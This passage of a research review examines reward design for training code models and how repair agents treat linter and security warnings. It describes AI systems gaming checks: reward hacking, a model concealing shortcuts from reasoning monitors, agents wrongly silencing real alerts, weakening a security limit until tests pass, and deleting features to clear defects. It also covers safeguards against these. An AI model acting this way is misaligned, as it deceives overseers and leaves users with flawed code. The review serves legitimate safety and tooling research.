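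Most of the gain came from the benchmark with the weaker measurements. On CyberSecEval, where a built-in checker checks security and another language model judges whether the code works, the average gain was 4.4 points. On CWEval, which runs tests, it was 1.5 points, and one of the three models got slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the similarity term, security improved by 2.0 points and function fell by 5.6, which fits the idea that rewarding a model for keeping the old structure helps programs keep working but prevents some repairs. The combined measure rose by half a point without the term, so on this evidence the term didn't improve the overall result.

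### Human raters and hidden tests as outside judges

The last column of the table describes a reward for general code quality. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined Pylint, Bandit, Mypy and other tools with checks of their own. They weigh each finding from 0.5 to 10 by severity, add the weights to a total W, and compute:

```
quality = 1 / (1 + W)
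reward  = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests passed + 0.5 × quality
```

The quality score falls most with the first finding. One low-severity finding cuts it from 1 to 0.5, and a second cuts it only to 0.33, so clearing the last finding raises the score much more than clearing one of ten. A properly formatted program with no findings gets a reward of 0.7 even if it fails every test, which is more than a fully working program gets with one medium-severity finding.

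Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with this reward and compared each with a copy trained without the quality part. Quality scores rose for all three, as expected, since the same tools supplied the quality part of the reward. The share of tests passed rose from 57% to 69% for Qwen 2.5 3B and barely changed for Llama 3.2 3B, but it fell from 31% to 22% for OLMo 2 1B. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer is therefore wrong for OLMo.

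To check for reward hacking, human experts compared pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, unlabelled and in random order. They preferred the solution from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs. This is good evidence that the training improved something people value, not only the tools' verdict. The comparison would have exposed empty programs or absurd workarounds.

The raters only had to click on the snippet that looked better, though, and that is a poor way to find an exploitable query or a subtle bug. They may also have liked the same visible features that the tools reward, such as type annotations. One published pair of programs shows a small but real improvement. The program from the model trained without the quality reward has an unused import and a handler that catches and ignores an error that can't occur there. The program from the model trained with the reward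 has neither.

Tests are a stricter check of whether code works. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used them to compare several rewards, one of which was only a Pylint score. They trained two diffusion models, which write a program by filling in and refining the whole text over many steps instead of going from left to right. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on an easier benchmark, HumanEval, and a harder one, LiveCodeBench. A problem counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass.

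| Reward in training | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes unit tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| contains code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| code parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |

At first sight, DiffuCoder learned to solve problems better from Pylint scores than from test results. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the training problems. When nearly every program fails its tests, nearly all get the same test reward and the model has little to learn from, but their Pylint scores still vary.

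But a reward for producing any code, regardless of quality, brought 11.3 points of the same 13.2-point gain on HumanEval. It also did twice as well as the Pylint score with Dream-Coder on the harder benchmark. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before this training, so the Pylint reward may have improved DiffuCoder, or the test reward may have made it worse.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about whether models take shortcuts. Ouyang and colleagues calculate the Pylint score only for output that contains code and parses, but a tidy program that solves the wrong problem could still score 10 out of 10. With the plain Pylint reward, the models' test results didn't collapse, as they would have if the models had drifted toward such programs.

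The results were less stable when the trainer revealed parts of the correct solution as hints during training. With three quarters of the solution revealed at random, DiffuCoder's HumanEval score fell to 32.1% under the Pylint reward but was almost unchanged, at 53.3%, under the test reward. None of these scores show whether the code became more secure or easier to maintain, because the tests check only whether it works.

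### A penalty on talking about shortcuts

A reward can also change how openly a model takes shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety documentation. The run was small and not part of any production model.

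During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the source of the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

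If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the telltale features did, then the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about 10%. Anyone judging the run by the model's wording would have reported a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

The incident suggests that penalizing suppressions when training on linters carries a risk. Counting each new `# nosec` comment as an alert removes the benefit of adding one, but the comment is the most visible way to evade a rule. A reward that penalizes the comment but misses the useless assignment could push a model toward the assignment, which evades the rule without leaving a trace. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

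### Does a learned shortcut spread?

A model that has learned to cheat one checker might become more willing to cheat in general. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The central result, as Golechha, Black and Bloom summarize it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, is that models that learned to hack coding tasks from Anthropic's own training system went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

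MacDiarmid and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the coding tasks and tracked its behavior on six tests of misalignment. All six scores got worse when the model began to hack successfully in more than 2% of its attempts. A comparison run used the same tasks but discouraged hacking, which helped separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning on code in general.

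MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that less misbehavior spread to other situations when the training prompts presented the hack as acceptable in that setting. What a model learns from a shortcut may therefore depend on whether the instructions forbid it.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later paper, found a weaker effect in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, which were trained on a large and varied set of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both models reliably learned to cheat, and they also cheated in new settings, such as a test against a strong chess program. But they sometimes passed up shortcuts that the researchers considered obvious, or made little effort to find any. GPT-OSS usually wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, and Kimi did not, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have been much better at detecting cheating by GPT-OSS.

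*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The easiest loophole to exploit requires only a particular comment in the code, and one of the harder ones requires changing the data from which the checker computes the right answer. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights in many variations. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the problem that passed because the tests were weak.

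The researchers then fine-tuned models directly on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited less than 5%.

The training formula helps explain why these results differ. The push toward an answer is proportional to how often the model already gives it, so a hack that almost never occurs receives almost no reinforcement, however large its reward. Anthropic's documents described hacks to the model in advance, which probably made early attempts more common, whereas EleutherAI's models had to discover unusual loopholes on their own.

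A model can write code that a linter rule misses without making any such discovery. In the early work on REAL and PurpCode, models produced empty programs without any hint, and many ordinary ways of writing a flawed program happen to escape a given rule. EleutherAI's negative result is therefore weak reassurance about linter rewards. The evidence that hacking spreads to other behavior is also hard to apply to linters, because the models in those experiments exploited faults in their tests, often despite clear signs of what the task required. A model trained on clean reports alone never sees the alerts, and it may drift toward undetected flaws without anything in its reasoning or prompt marking this as cheating.

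Developers would like to notice such a drift while it is still rare. In later work, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and used the copy's reasoning as a starting point for the original, to estimate how easily the original would start hacking. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. With a linter reward, developers can check more directly by running exploits or hidden security tests on a sample of the model's programs throughout training and comparing the trend in those results with the trend in clean linter reports.

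## How developers and repair agents treat warnings in practice

Programmers who suppress an alert usually leave a comment in the code that researchers can count years later. These comments show how people treat alerts in ordinary work and provide a baseline for judging agents.

### Why people suppress alerts

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, searched 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint. They found 7,357 suppressions in 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per thousand lines. One project had 3,200 of them, and 14 had none. The count excludes rules that projects turn off in their settings files, as 26 of the projects do. At least one project's code dates from 2023, before coding agents were common, so people probably wrote nearly all of these suppressions.

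About 35% of the suppressions concern conventions, such as variable naming. Another 18% concern handlers that catch too many kinds of errors. Only 39 suppressions (0.5%) concern security. The count doesn't include the alerts that programmers fixed, so it doesn't show that they take security alerts more seriously.

To learn the reasons, Hu and colleagues read commits (saved sets of changes) that mention linting and wrote to the developers. This gave them 206 suppressed alerts from 33 commits. They also used 240 alerts from student projects in Java and JavaScript. The students had to justify every alert they left unfixed, and some gave more than one reason.

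| Why the alert stayed | Python projects | Student projects |
|---|---|---|
| false alarm | 31% | 38% |
| correct alert, but the developer chose not to act | 49% | 9% |
| unsuitable linter settings | 0% | 38% |
| misleading message | 6% | 8% |
| code from a third party | 4% | 8% |
| unknown | 11% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues name false alarms as the most common reason, at 34% overall, but this ranking depends on the student projects. In the Python projects, developers more often agreed with the alert but left the code alone, usually because the project followed its own conventions (73 alerts) or the fix seemed like a lot of work for little benefit (26 alerts).

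More than half of the students' false alarms come from one fault in PMD's parser, which couldn't handle the JavaScript keywords `async` and `await` and skipped some of the statements around them. PMD therefore reported error handlers as unnecessary, including one that responded to the user when a database query failed. A student who followed that warning would have deleted a handler that the program needed. Suppressing the warning can be the right answer in such cases because it leaves the working code unchanged.

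Suppressions can stay in the code after they stop hiding alerts, though. Hu and colleagues followed 2,146 suppressions through the history of ten Python projects. Programmers who removed a suppression usually did so within months, but some suppressions stayed for more than eight years. In the newest versions of these projects, 51% of suppressions no longer hid any alert. Some unused suppressions later hid new alerts, as did suppressions that covered a whole file. One comment at the top of a test file hid three alerts at first and 56 more later.

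The study by Hu and colleagues provides a baseline for how often and why people suppress alerts, but the researchers didn't measure how often people suppressed an alert about a real flaw.

### An agent that classifies before it repairs

Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, present an agent that makes this decision for SonarQube alerts in Java programs. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and handles one alert at a time:

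1. The model reads the rule's documentation and the code, and can search the project for other uses of a variable or function. It then answers three questions: whether the rule applies here, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program. It has up to 20 steps to reach a verdict.
2. If the verdict is "real", the model edits the code, in several files if necessary. If the verdict is "false", it adds a suppression, preferably the comment `//NOSONAR` on the flagged line. It has up to 40 steps for this.
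3. The system approves the change if the project builds, SonarQube no longer reports the alert and reports nothing new, and the project's tests pass. Otherwise the model receives the errors and tries again.

The classification step is meant to keep models from damaging code by following mistaken alerts. In one project, for example, SonarQube flagged a private field as unused and recommended deleting it. But the Lombok library generates code that uses the field, so deleting it would break the program. A later version of SonarQube no longer makes this mistake.

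Joos and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 alerts from 106 projects. They drew one alert for each of 291 rules and another 709 at random. About 88% of the alerts concerned maintainability, and only 3% concerned security. The agent judged 696 alerts real and 304 false, and 968 of its changes passed the approval checks. It took an average of 4.4 minutes and 2.9 cents to process each alert.

To find out how many of these changes were right, one of the researchers checked the 291 alerts drawn by rule.

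| Agent's verdict | Alerts checked | Verdict correct | Correctly fixed or suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | 191 | 186 | 170 |
| false | 100 | 81 | 81 |

By this count, the agent handled 86.3% of the alerts correctly. One person who helped build the system made these judgments, although the researchers discussed unclear cases.

### When the same model judges and silences

Of the 100 alerts that the agent dismissed as false, 19 were real. Given the sample size, this result would be consistent with a true share of real alerts among those dismissed of about 12% to 28%. The 19 alerts were 9% of the 205 real alerts in the full sample.

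The approval checks can hardly catch a wrong suppression, because a suppression comment removes the alert by design and doesn't affect the build or the tests. The system approved 303 of the agent's 304 suppressions, so it must have approved at least 18 of the 19 wrong ones.

Calling an alert false is the easier way to finish the task, since 99.7% of suppressions passed the checks, compared with 95.6% of repairs. Asking the model whether a safe fix is possible may make wrong suppressions more likely, because the model can dismiss a real alert when it merely sees no way to repair the flaw. The design works against this by making the model commit to a verdict before it attempts a repair, so it isn't supposed to fall back on a suppression after several failures. But none of the approval checks, as the paper describes them, looks for new suppression comments.

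Joos and colleagues point out that a wrong suppression leaves the program's behavior unchanged, whereas a wrong repair can break it. A wrong suppression is therefore less harmful at first, but SonarQube will not report the flaw in any later scan. The `//NOSONAR` comment also hides alerts from all other rules on that line, including alerts caused by later edits.

A second reader could probably catch many of the wrong verdicts. The agent misclassified 24 warnings, including five false alarms that it called real, and in 11 of the 24 cases its verdict contradicted information it had already collected. A developer who reviewed only the suppressions would read about 30% of the cases, and some would take seconds to check. In one, SonarQube flagged a function for passing two version numbers in reverse order, and the agent added the comment "Intentional param inversion". The function's name, `compareNewerIsGreater`,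 and the name of the one it calls, `compareNewerIsLower`, make the reason clear.

The checks can also lead an agent to weaken a genuine repair. SonarQube flagged a program that unpacked archives without a limit, which lets a small malicious file expand until it exhausts the computer's resources. The agent added a limit on the compression ratio, two tests failed, and the agent raised the limit until they passed. Joos and colleagues present this as a success, and it may be one, but neither the tests nor SonarQube can show whether the higher limit still stops an attack.

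### Repair agents in commercial use

SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, acquired a repair agent called AutoCodeRover in early 2025 and adapted it to fix SonarQube's alerts. *AutoCodeRover* (Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting product. A few clients first tried it in July 2025, and it entered an open beta for enterprise customers of the cloud service in April 2026.

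The agent starts when a pull request (a proposed change to a project) exceeds the project's limits on things like new alerts or duplicated code. It groups alerts that are close together in the code, drafts a patch for each group and runs SonarQube on the result. It then merges the patches and repeats these steps for any alerts that remain. Finally, it explains each edit to the developer who opened the pull request, and only that developer can accept the changes.

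The developer's final decision on a patch matters because SonarQube is also used to validate the patch. The paper's description of this validation doesn't mention running the project's tests, although they would normally run once the developer accepts the patch. One of the paper's examples shows what SonarQube can miss. A Java program printed the result of a slow calculation, which broke a rule against printing directly. The agent sent the result to a debugging log instead, but this triggered another alert because the program still ran the calculation when the log was off. In the final version, the program does the calculation only when debug logging is on. SonarQube raises no alerts on this version, but anyone who relied on the printed result no longer gets it by default.

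Some of the agent's security precautions restrict what it can repair. It hides all comments from the model so that nobody can use them to plant instructions, but this also hides any comment that explains why a strange-looking line is correct. The agent discards patches that import unfamiliar libraries, because models sometimes invent library names and an attacker can publish malicious code under those names. That would presumably rule out the hardened XML parser, which was the most reliable repair in the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues.

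Mirchev and colleagues quote a satisfied client, but they don't report how many patches developers accepted, how many were correct or how many contained suppressions. *WhatsCode* (2025), about a system at the messaging service WhatsApp, reports that developers merged over 1,000 AI-written changes addressing 11 types of linter alert. For one type, the system generated 632 changes, of which people left 304 unedited and abandoned 68, including 52 whose code they considered unfixable. People found many of the changes usable, but the figures don't separate repairs from suppressions.

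### The missing count for coding agents

No one has reliably counted how often coding agents suppress alerts in real projects. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) give the closest figures in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*. They studied 438 pull requests in which agents such as Devin and OpenAI's Codex restructured Python code. From these they selected 100 cases with especially large drops in Pylint or Bandit alerts and recorded how the alerts disappeared. They found one new suppression, two deleted "to do" comments that Pylint had flagged, and 42 deletions of other code.

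These numbers can't be turned into rates. In the study by Hu and colleagues, about nine in ten of the suppressions that still had an effect hid a single alert, so a change that adds a suppression will rarely be among those with the largest drops in alerts, while a change that deletes a lot of code often will. Nobody determined how much of the deleted code the programs still needed, and the agents were asked to restructure code, not to clear alerts.

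The cases still illustrate how a warning count can fall. Bandit flags `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition doesn't hold, because Python can skip them in optimized mode. Outside test files, the agents deleted such a statement 16 times and replaced it with a permanent check only four times. Deleting it is fine if the condition always holds. Otherwise, the program loses a protection even though Bandit reports fewer warnings.

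To count unjustified suppressions reliably, someone would have to take a representative sample of the alerts that agents tried to clear and judge whether each suppression was justified. Comparing agents with people would require the same data for people. The figure of 1.1 suppressions per thousand lines doesn't provide this, because it measures how common suppressions are in finished code, not the share of alerts that programmers chose to suppress.

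### A measured safeguard against deletion

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (November 2026) tested a safeguard against agents clearing alerts by deleting the new feature that contains the flaw. The experiment used 25 pull requests with 31 planted defects, such as a data module that breaks the project's rules by importing code from a web page's module. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times, in some runs without outside help and in others with reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker developed by Wynter's company. The safeguard is a CodeAssure check that warns the agent if it has removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the experiment with this check turned off.

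The table shows how many of the 125 runs ended with the defects gone but with the agent having removed or emptied a new file, or undone a renaming that the change was meant to make.

| Model | No checker | CodeAssure without deletion check | CodeAssure with deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

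The deletion check worked on all three models. The first column shows that agents delete features even when they have no checker to satisfy, and that the largest model did so most often. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have counted all of these runs as successes.

With the full system, the share of runs in which the agent repaired every defect, kept the feature and left code that compiles rose from 26% to 69% for Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet and from 45% to 93% for Fable. These gains are far larger than those in most linter experiments, probably in large part because the reports were better. CodeAssure detected all 31 planted defects and reported nothing that needed action on five pull requests without defects, so the agents had few or no false alarms. Ordinary tools would have helped less, since nine free ones together detected only eight of the defects. Wynter's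 company sells CodeAssure, so an independent replication would be valuable. The experiment doesn't show how often agents suppress alerts, because a suppression comment would not have removed a planted defect.

### Safeguards that people recommend

Other safeguards are in use, but the evidence for them is limited to descriptions and advice. The simplest is a written instruction to the agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of them. Among the files with rules about writing tests, 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass, according to a language model that classified the rules. The survey didn't measure whether agents comply.

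A linter can also enforce a ban on suppressions. Abramov (2025), in *Suppressions of Suppressions*, recalls a rule at Facebook that reported suppressions of certain other rules, such as those that prevent a programmer from taking down the whole site. In a repair loop, such a rule would raise a new alert for each of these suppressions. But a programmer or an agent can suppress the new alert too. Abramov therefore suggests requiring either a link to a tracking ticket or a central team's approval for each double suppression.

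Requiring a reason for dismissing a warning is unlikely to be enough unless a person reads it. CodeCureAgent had to give a reason for each verdict, and 19 of the 100 dismissals that Joos and colleagues checked were still wrong.

A recorded baseline lets a team adopt a strict rule without first fixing or suppressing every old violation. *Introducing bulk suppressions* explains how this works in ESLint, a linter for JavaScript. A command records in a file how many times each source file violates each rule. ESLint then reports a source file's violations of a rule only if their number rises above the recorded count, and it then reports all of them, old and new. It also reports entries that no longer match any violation, and a cleanup command removes them. This addresses the leftover suppressions that Hu and colleagues found in every project they studied in detail.

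The baseline stores only a count, so an agent can fix one old violation and add a new one of the same kind in the same file without triggering an alert, even if the new one is more serious. An agent that can run the command or edit the baseline file could also record its own violations as old ones. Developers can prevent this by making the file read-only for the agent, as Wynter did with the projects' rule files.
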